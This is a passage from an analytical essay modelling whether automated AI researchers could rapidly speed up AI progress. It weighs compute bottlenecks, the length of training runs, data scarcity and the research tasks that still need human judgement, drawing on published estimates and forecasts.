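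R = (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is labour, E is experiment compute, and a is the weight on compute. R is research output, which replaces research effort in the Jones equation. Both inputs equal 1 at today's level and have equal weights, so R is also 1.

Suppose automated researchers raise labour tenfold while the chips stay the same. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and the bracket contains 0.5 for compute plus 0.05 for labour. Research output therefore rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times its original level. Adding more labour shrinks the labour term towards zero but leaves the compute term at 0.5, so output can never exceed 1/0.5, or twice its original level.

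When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times the square root of labour. Ten times the labour then gives 3.2 times the output, and output can grow without limit as labour increases. The table shows research output, as a multiple of today's, for larger increases in labour on the same chips.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
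| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

A σ slightly below 1 makes little difference when the increase in labour is small. At a σ of 0.83, output can grow at most about 32-fold, but ten times the labour still gives only 12% less output than at a σ of 1. With a thousand times the labour, output is less than a third of what it would be at 1. The value of σ therefore matters much more for Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which starts with a 900-fold rise in labour, than for the roughly tenfold labour speedup Cotra infers for Anthropic.

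Giving labour and computing power equal weights is also a guess. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to how strongly output responds to it, so spending shares can be used as the weights. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is a third, ten times the labour gives only 1.4 times the output at a σ of 0.5, and 2.2 times at a σ of 1.

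Once labour is abundant, research output is limited to a fixed multiple of experiment compute, so progress continues as fast as the company's supply of chips grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs have roughly tripled each year. If that continued, a one-time doubling of research output would eventually put a company's methods about eight months ahead of where they would otherwise be. A 32-fold increase would put them a little over three years ahead.

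In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale work out how σ affects whether acceleration can sustain itself. If σ is above 1, returns to research above 1 are enough to sustain it. If σ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, returns must exceed 2, because only half the weight falls on the input that grows. If σ is below 1, research output levels off, and growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

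### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, and how a company responds to such a change shows how easily it can substitute one for the other. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company with a σ of 0.5 buys about three times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of the budget falls. With a σ of 2, it buys a hundred times as much, and the share rises.

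They fitted two versions of the production function to 27 company-years of data. The raw-compute version counts all research compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. As compute got cheaper, the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it.

The frontier version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. It replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute. Because training runs grew so much, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent relatively more on experiments, which suggests they could not easily do without them.

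This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must keep up with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the raw-compute version. But if that version described research correctly, adding training compute to the calculation should not have reversed the answer, as it did.

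The raw-compute estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices, and σ drops to 0.89 when they use a different method. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions a σ below 1 prevents self-sustaining acceleration in all but implausible cases. The difference might not matter in practice for a long time, because a σ of 0.89 would cap research output at around 300 times today's level.

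Both versions depend on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute researchers used at each company, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the frontier version can't show what companies did when such experiments became scarcer or more plentiful.

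A σ near 0 is also hard to reconcile with how companies hired. According to Whitfill and Wu's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2022 to 2024. If the number of frontier experiments stayed the same and extra researchers were useless without extra experiments, most of the new researchers would have added nothing.

The remaining data involve a lot of guesswork. The headcounts mix researchers with operations and product staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in which year. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's findings on σ inconclusive.

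Cunningham and colleagues suggest more direct tests. A company could randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Later estimates of where research compute goes differ greatly from the one-third assumption. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. The final training runs of released models accounted for 10% of that spending, and the rest went to trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

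Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 23% of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, although each company spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI.

Part of the conflict with Whitfill and Wu's assumption may come from definitions, since a company can count a large trial run as training. A wrong ratio would not bias their estimate of σ if it were wrong by the same factor every year. But the ratio seems to change. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

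Companies spend a large share of their computing power on experiments, which shows that they value experiments highly, but they might still manage with fewer. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because chips sit idle between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs. Automated researchers could recover some of this lost time without more chips.

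Automated researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, the share must have started at 1% or less, so this figure alone doesn't show that coding agents have displaced many experiments.

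The supply of AI labour can also grow faster than the supply of chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If this continues, labour will become more and more plentiful relative to experiment compute, and a low σ will have a stronger effect.

### Cheaper and smaller experiments

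Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, sceptics used estimates of σ from other industries. Oberfield and Raval had estimated it at about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value limits research to about six times its present speed. Davidson responded to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

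He pointed out that the ratio of labour to capital often changes only about twofold in such studies, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster, which is triple the ceiling for a σ of 0.5. Better researchers presumably choose better experiments, which is one way to replace compute with labour.

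Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given capability. Labour and experiments would then both grow during a software explosion, so a low σ would not impose a ceiling, since it does so only if one input stays fixed.

This saving disappears if experiments must stay near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that better methods raise the effective compute of experiments and of the main training runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. A company could avoid this by holding its main models at a fixed capability for a while and using the saved compute for research. But it might then learn more about building today's models with less compute than about building better ones.

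Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of frontier size. He also notes that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. If near-frontier experiments were essential, he argues, this would have slowed progress in methods, and he thinks it did not.

Small experiments have misled researchers before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should use much more data than those rules recommended, a result known as the Chinchilla rule. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research that traces such discrepancies to small-scale experiments, and a literature survey that found predictions from small models unreliable.

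Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) includes a similar account from inside a company. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Innovations can also fail at small scale and work at large scale. Ho thinks that training models to reason step by step, for example, would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

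Automated researchers might learn to extrapolate from small experiments better than people. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version includes a number for how far researchers can scale an experiment down and still trust the result. This number doesn't affect their conclusions, but only because they assume it is constant. If people need experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run and automated researchers need only a ten-thousandth, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments.

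The rest of Davidson's case relies more on judgement. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers using today's chips would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could save compute in so many ways. He adds that a company needs only one way to improve AI without much compute, such as better data or better software around existing models. But he admits that a sceptic could accept that the maximum speed is low.

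Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. If efficiency normally triples each year, that would be about ten years of progress in methods. A σ of 0.83 would allow this, but a σ of 0.71 would rule it out, because research could never go more than six times as fast.

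Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, but still thinks there is about a 15% chance of a similar software gain in a year. His forecast falls within Davidson's range, so they disagree more about the argument than about the likely outcome.

### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured improvement in methods came from using a few ideas with ever more training compute. This could also explain why methods kept improving while near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

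They started from an earlier estimate that the efficiency of training language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they trained small transformers and replaced modern components with older ones. Most of the individual changes made less than a twofold difference. Combined, the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an older network design) to transformers, improved efficiency about eightfold at small scale. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, brought the total to 76-fold.

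Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. The researchers extended this trend to the amount of compute developers typically used for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's rules to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
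| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| All combined | About 3,360-fold |

The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule both bring larger gains at larger scale, and together they account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured logarithmically. If this estimate is right, a company that could not increase its training compute would lose what has been the main source of efficiency gains.

The measured rate of progress then depends on which design a modern type of transformer is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year simply because developers train larger models, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. Ho concludes that estimates of the returns to research are too high if they count gains from bigger training runs as results of research. He also thinks many of these estimates understate how fast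 software has improved, which biases them downward.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most frontier progress to compute. It finds that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry made compute only 7.5 times as effective. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Private know-how can therefore still make a large difference, and automated researchers could add to that know-how.

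The evidence for scale dependence comes from very small experiments, which is a weakness if results do depend on scale. By Ho's count, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude in compute. They also stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning and other post-training methods. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

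Cunningham and colleagues reply instead that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If their compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of smaller training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but he doesn't rule out that automated researchers could find them.

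### If the supply of compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI capabilities if labour made no difference. They measure capabilities by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

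One version of the Jones equation treats experiment compute as the only research input. Algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon then grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute's growth rate halves, theirs do too. OpenAI's spending projections implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI in the model reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the past trend suggests.

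The model assumes that compute is the bottleneck, so its results are not evidence that it is. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a software-only acceleration, and say they chose it mainly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. They checked part of the model on two families of open AI models and found that the time horizon rises with training compute in much the same way in both, but this doesn't test whether labour can replace experiments.

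The supply of chips is still growing fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

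The leading developers have been growing faster than the market. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so experiment compute may have grown at a different rate.

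More chips raise the ceiling on research output in proportion. At a σ of 0.5, a company could do up to twice as much research as today with its current experiment compute, and up to six times as much if it tripled that compute. But past progress already relied on this growth in compute, so most of the increase would be needed to keep up the old pace as ideas get harder to find.

Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow because larger projects take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. If the number of automated researchers keeps growing in the meantime, the ratio of labour to experiment compute could move far outside the range in which anyone has estimated σ.

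## Whether the length of training runs sets the pace

A company that is short of chips can buy more, but it can't reduce serial time by adding researchers, because each step must finish before the next can begin. If automated researchers can only improve through a new model, and that model takes three months to train, a million of them will wait as long as ten would.

Suppose a company brings out a new generation of its model every six months, after three months of research and three of training. Automated researchers then do the research ten times as fast:

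3/10 + 3 = 3.3 months

The cycle shrinks from 6 months to 3.3, a speedup of 1.8. Even if research took no time, training would still take 3 months, so the speedup could not exceed 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with training as the part that doesn't get faster.

### What the six-month cycle leaves out

The twofold limit on the speedup holds only if every generation of models brings the same gain. Eth and Davidson of Forethought write that long training could slow progress drastically if each generation of automated researchers can build systems only slightly more intelligent than itself. But if faster research lets the company put several times as many improvements into each model, progress can more than double even if new models arrive no more often than before.

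The cycle also treats research and training as separate steps. As Davidson points out in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a company can keep improving its methods while the next model trains. During those months, its researchers lack only the unfinished model's help.

Anthropic's recent pace offers a rough test. Cotra reports that staff there informally estimate that internal models speed up their labour by a factor of about 12. By her square rule, research would go about 3.5 times as fast, and the six-month cycle would run about 1.6 times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 2, which is more than the cycle allows, but 1.6 is well within METR's range.

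Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR dealt with training time.

### Trading run length for compute

Developers choose how long to train. On a fixed cluster of chips, cutting a run from three months to one leaves a third of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, so a year of better methods would make up the loss. Across its range of twofold to sixfold, this would take between 7 and 19 months. If methods improved three times as fast as before, which is the top of the range Cotra infers for Anthropic, it would take four months. The setback happens only once, and the developer can then train a new model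 every month.

Faster progress also gives developers a reason to shorten their runs. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier allows a longer run, but with older methods and chips. If L is the length of the run in years, and g is the combined growth rate of methods and of the computing power a dollar buys, the effective compute of the finished run is proportional to:

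L × e^(−gL)

The longest worthwhile training run lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of methods and chips. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is about 1.4 and the limit is 8.6 months, the same figure Epoch AI reports. If methods improved three times as fast, the limit would fall to 3.3 months, and if they improved ten times as fast, to about one month. The calculation assumes that a company can't adopt better methods partway through a run.

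Eth and Davidson describe how training runs could keep getting shorter throughout an intelligence explosion. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months, since the total approaches 2/(1 − 0.75). Each of these reductions uses up only a 1.33-fold gain in efficiency. If each run takes 90% as long, the limit is 20 months.

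In practice, each generation would still need some minimum training time. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. They add that the efficiency gains used to shorten runs might be the ones progress needed to keep accelerating.

### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Davidson has estimated the delay from retraining in two ways, with widely different results. He first assumes that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or more than ten. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving the training time, which uses up one more doubling. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. In an extreme case where the pace doubled with every doubling of software, retraining would make acceleration take twice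 as long.

This assumes that a company can still spread a smaller training run across all its chips. If it can't, Davidson writes, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

His second estimate uses a toy model in which full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Half the compute goes to finding better methods, and the other half keeps training the same AI model. Capabilities in the toy model eventually become infinite, which stands in for reaching whatever the real limit is. The table shows how many months that takes.

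| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The rows also differ in how fast software improves at the start. The first doubling takes 1.4 months in the top row and half a month in the bottom one. With a first run of 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and Davidson thinks it is unlikely to take less than ten months. This delay is much greater than his first estimate of 20% because that estimate assumes companies have already shortened their training runs as progress sped up. A sudden jump to full automation would leave them no time to do so.

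The version of Davidson and Houlden's simulation that includes retraining follows the gentler estimate. It gives a 19% chance of ten years of progress in one year, compared with 17% without retraining. The small rise may be random, or it may occur because companies can lengthen their runs again as progress slows, which softens the slowdown. But Davidson and Houlden already allowed for training time when they estimated the initial speedup, and that estimate largely determines their one-year results, so the comparison can't show whether training time would keep the initial speedup small.

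### Better models without a new pretraining run

Much of the training time goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Companies can improve a finished model without repeating this stage. They can train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. They can give it better tools or have several copies divide up a task. They can also reduce the computing power each copy needs, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely, so that the same chips can immediately run more automated researchers.

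Recent progress suggests that such gains can be large. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, and linked this to reasoning models. Developers make these models largely through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also takes time. Eth and Davidson noted in 2025 that the later stages of training were becoming longer and more important, although they were still much shorter than pretraining. If most progress comes to depend on reinforcement learning, the length of those runs could become the new serial limit.

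### Run lengths and release dates

Epoch AI estimated in 2025, based on 38 models, that the training time of leading language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If training time kept growing at that rate, runs would reach the limit of about nine months around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

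The trend implies runs of roughly seven months by late 2026. Chan and colleagues give three months or more, so run lengths may have stopped growing. Neither figure is evidence that developers have begun to shorten their runs, which the workaround requires.

New models nevertheless appear much more often. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the flagship releases of seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average time between a developer's releases therefore fell from seven months to three and a half, and then to just under two.

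Anthropic released three versions of Claude Opus in the four months from February to May 2026, according to *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?*, so the average gap between them was shorter than a three-month training run. monkfrom.earth's *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days* notes that Anthropic also released Mythos Preview about a week before the second of them. A company can release models this close together by training several at once or by updating one it has already trained. Release dates alone don't show which Anthropic did, but they do show that a company doesn't have to start and finish a new training run between releases.

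Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can spread the same improvement over more releases. Epoch AI corrected for this when it measured acceleration, and its main conclusions held. Release figures also vary by developer and by what people count. In June 2026, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* found that two developers were releasing models faster and three were not. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* cites a count in which the average gap between models that set a new benchmark record fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

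### Other steps that take time

Some skills may be slow to train because the tasks are slow. If it takes a month to find out whether an attempt at a task succeeded, a model can go through at most 12 rounds of trying and learning in a year. Running a thousand copies gives it more examples in each round but doesn't increase the number of rounds. Faster AI shortens the model's own work on the task, but not the wait for an experiment to finish or a customer to respond.

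In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss this problem for products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. Developers have to wait for data from real-world use before they can learn from these products' failures, and people may not want to be test subjects. The delay matters less for AI research because much of the work happens on the company's own computers.

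Safety testing can also add time. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to Lorica, nearly as long as a three-month training run. If progress were twice as fast as before, 11 weeks would bring as much of it as five months used to. However, the investigation was a study of the company's research, not a test that a model had to pass before release. Tests before a public release slow the feedback loop only if the company also holds back internal use until they are complete. Otherwise, it can use the model in its own research first.

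Getting more chips takes longer still. Epoch AI estimates that an order of tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year to arrive, a data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, so these times are not fixed. Still, a company that suddenly wanted to shorten its training runs by using more chips would mostly be limited to those it already had or had ordered.

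### How large a speedup training time allows

Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of progress at the recent pace. Suppose a company trains one model after another on a fixed stock of chips, and prepares the improvements for each model while the previous one trains. The table shows how many times more effective compute each model would need than the one before it to fit several years of progress into one year.

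| Length of each run | Models in a year | Gain per model for 3 years of progress | Gain per model for 10 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 5.6-fold | 316-fold |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.8-fold | 6.8-fold |

Three-month training runs do not rule out a threefold speedup if automated researchers can make methods 5.6 times as efficient during each run. At the usual rate of threefold a year, methods would become only 1.3 times as efficient in that time. A tenfold speedup looks much harder with runs this long, because each model would have to improve on the last by as much as two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and researchers would have to make that progress without help from any model in between.

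With one-month training runs, a company would need about the same gain for a tenfold speedup as it would for a threefold speedup with three-month runs. But it would also have to make up for the threefold loss of training compute from the shorter runs, and find each gain in a third of the time.

If every generation needs a new pretraining run of a month or more, an explosion cannot pass through many generations in a few weeks. An explosion within weeks would have to come from reinforcement learning, better tools and cheaper inference, which Davidson's estimates leave out.

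## Whether data and human judgement hold automated research back

Even with plenty of chips and short training runs, a company needs good training data and judgement about which research is worth doing. More automated researchers may not supply either. Too little data would limit how capable models become, even with better methods, and automated researchers without enough judgement would run many experiments quickly but learn little from them.

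### What can run short

Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 work produced the Chinchilla rule, found that a model and its training text should grow in about equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore calls for about ten times as much text, and people don't write more because a company has bought more chips. Hoffmann and colleagues described a model's error in predicting text with this formula:

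error = c + a/N^x + b/D^y

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are positive constants estimated from experiments. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third. If the supply of text stops growing, the error cannot fall below c + b/D^y, however large the model becomes.

Hard training tasks can also become scarce. In reinforcement learning, a model learns most from tasks it solves only some of the time, because if every attempt gets the same score, there is no way to tell from the scores which attempts to imitate. As models improve, the old tasks become too easy. If the next useful task takes an expert a week to solve, people may need even longer to write it and check its scoring.

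Feedback from the real world, such as whether customers kept using a product, can be scarce as well as slow to arrive.

In Cunningham and colleagues' models, data helps to produce capabilities, while labour and experiment compute help to produce better methods. If data is short, algorithmic efficiency could therefore rise quickly while capabilities lag. This would weaken the feedback loop, because each advance in methods would improve automated researchers less.

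### Getting more from the same data

Cunningham and colleagues cite papers on both sides of this question. In one of them, from 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that most progress in methods is "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as adding data. In the formula above, such progress multiplies D. If new methods let a model learn twice as much from every passage, the third term shrinks as much as it would if the company had twice as much text.

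The 2024 paper's findings are encouraging for text but provide little evidence about other data. According to Tadepalli, the paper covers the pretraining of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Developers could still find more text during most of that period, and they had barely begun to train models on long tasks. Past gains of this kind also don't guarantee that methods will improve fast enough to replace new text entirely.

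AI can also get around the shortage by producing tasks that a computer can check. For example, one model can break a working program, and another can earn a reward if its repair passes the program's original tests. Nobody has to write the task or grade the answer, and the first model can make the faults harder to find as the second improves. This turns part of the data shortage into a compute shortage, because the models need chips to write and attempt the tasks.

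Much of AI research suits this approach, since a computer can measure whether training code runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. Choosing a research direction doesn't, because its value may become clear only after months of experiments, and a bad result may mean either that the idea was wrong or that someone tested it badly. Companies would therefore find it hardest to generate the data they need to teach models judgement.

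Selling AI products can bring in more data too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models increase economic output, which generates data and pays for more data. They expect loops through the wider economy to be slower than those inside AI research, so this one is more likely to ease a data shortage over years than to drive an explosion within months.

### When a tenth of the work still needs people

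The weak-link argument is based on the idea that research tasks are complements, meaning that more of one cannot fully make up for too little of another. Flawless code is of little use in an experiment designed to answer the wrong question. If AI can do a large amount of some tasks but people must still do the rest, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go.

Suppose a team divides its time evenly among 100 equally important tasks. AI then takes over 90 of them and does unlimited amounts of each for free. The effect depends on σ, which here measures how easily one research task can replace another, and on whether the people who did those 90 tasks can help with the other ten.

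| σ between tasks | Research output if only the original people do the ten human tasks | Research output if everyone moves to the ten human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 |

With a σ of 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so free labour on the 90 tasks helps only if people do more of the other ten. Moving the whole team to those ten multiplies the effort on each of them by ten, so research output rises tenfold, as Amdahl's law also predicts. If AI did the 90 tasks ten times as fast instead of for free, output would rise only 5.3-fold.

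If σ were higher, a team with poor judgement about which experiments to run could partly compensate by running a hundred small ones and keeping the best. Tadepalli takes his baseline σ of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. He draws on studies of labour and capital in the wider economy as well as on AI research, but nobody has measured this σ directly for research tasks.

The right-hand column also applies only if people can switch jobs. An engineer who used to write training code may not be good at choosing research directions. If the judgement that matters comes from a few exceptional researchers, as Lambert suspects, the middle column is more accurate. Those researchers could still save some time by handing over all their other work.

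Anthropic argues that AI would bring "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learned to choose directions well, because people could concentrate on the few per cent of the work that requires this. This doesn't quite follow, because automation can keep raising the limit on research speed only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. If that share stayed at 5%, research could, in the strictest case, go at most 20 times as fast.

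OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Its researchers now use coding agents for many kinds of work, but high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote up to August 2026. This gives some idea of what people still do, but a plan takes far fewer words than a program, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it.

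In the six months before the report, people also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figure shows that agents often need people, but it doesn't measure how much of the work people did, because an intervention might be a short correction or a complete change of approach.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

Anthropic has tested a small part of research judgement directly. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session it identified a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track, for a total of 129 moments.

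Various Claude models saw only the work from before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

With 129 moments, chance could move either percentage by about eight or nine points. The improvement is still probably real, because the models were tested on the same moments and the gap is 13 points.

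The test doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every research decision resembled those in one set or the other, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would win more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in at least two thirds of decisions.

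Claude, as the judge, may also favour the kind of answer that Claude models give. The result for strong human moves shows that it doesn't always do so, but doesn't rule out a smaller bias. The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's path, but could only predict where the model's suggestion would have led.

Anthropic considers the test relevant because everyday research is largely a series of such decisions. But each decision came within a project that a person had already chosen. Choosing a project is a different skill, and a bad choice can waste months rather than an afternoon.

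There is even less evidence on the depth of AI's ideas. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR rated how original the idea behind each record was, and rated all four records credited partly to AI agents as shallow or moderate. It warned that recent human records looked similar, so four were too few to show that AI's ideas are shallower than humans'.

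The contest offers some support for Anthropic's view that most progress comes from incremental work. By METR's count, shallow and moderate contributions made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31 times. But many of them applied methods invented elsewhere. One record brought a 30% speedup mainly by adopting a newly released software library. If those outside inventions stopped, automated researchers that were good only at applying them would run out of new methods to apply.

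### A human share that keeps shrinking

If every advance in AI leaves less for people to do, the weak links might never stop progress from accelerating. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, worked out in October 2026 how fast the human share would have to shrink. He keeps the Jones equation but uses A for the overall level of AI technology. Progress in A has two effects:

share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

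output per unit of inference compute, on tasks AI can do, is proportional to A^η

He calls the share of tasks that AI can do its capability, and its output per unit of compute its efficiency. A larger μ (mu) means that the human share shrinks faster, and a larger η (eta) means that automated researchers become cheaper to run faster. With fixed chips and a fixed human staff, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

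λη/β > 1

λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first condition applies the Jones equation's test of research returns to the supply of automated labour, and the second applies it to the ceiling that human tasks impose. A lower σ makes the second condition harder to meet, because the remaining human tasks then hold research back more.

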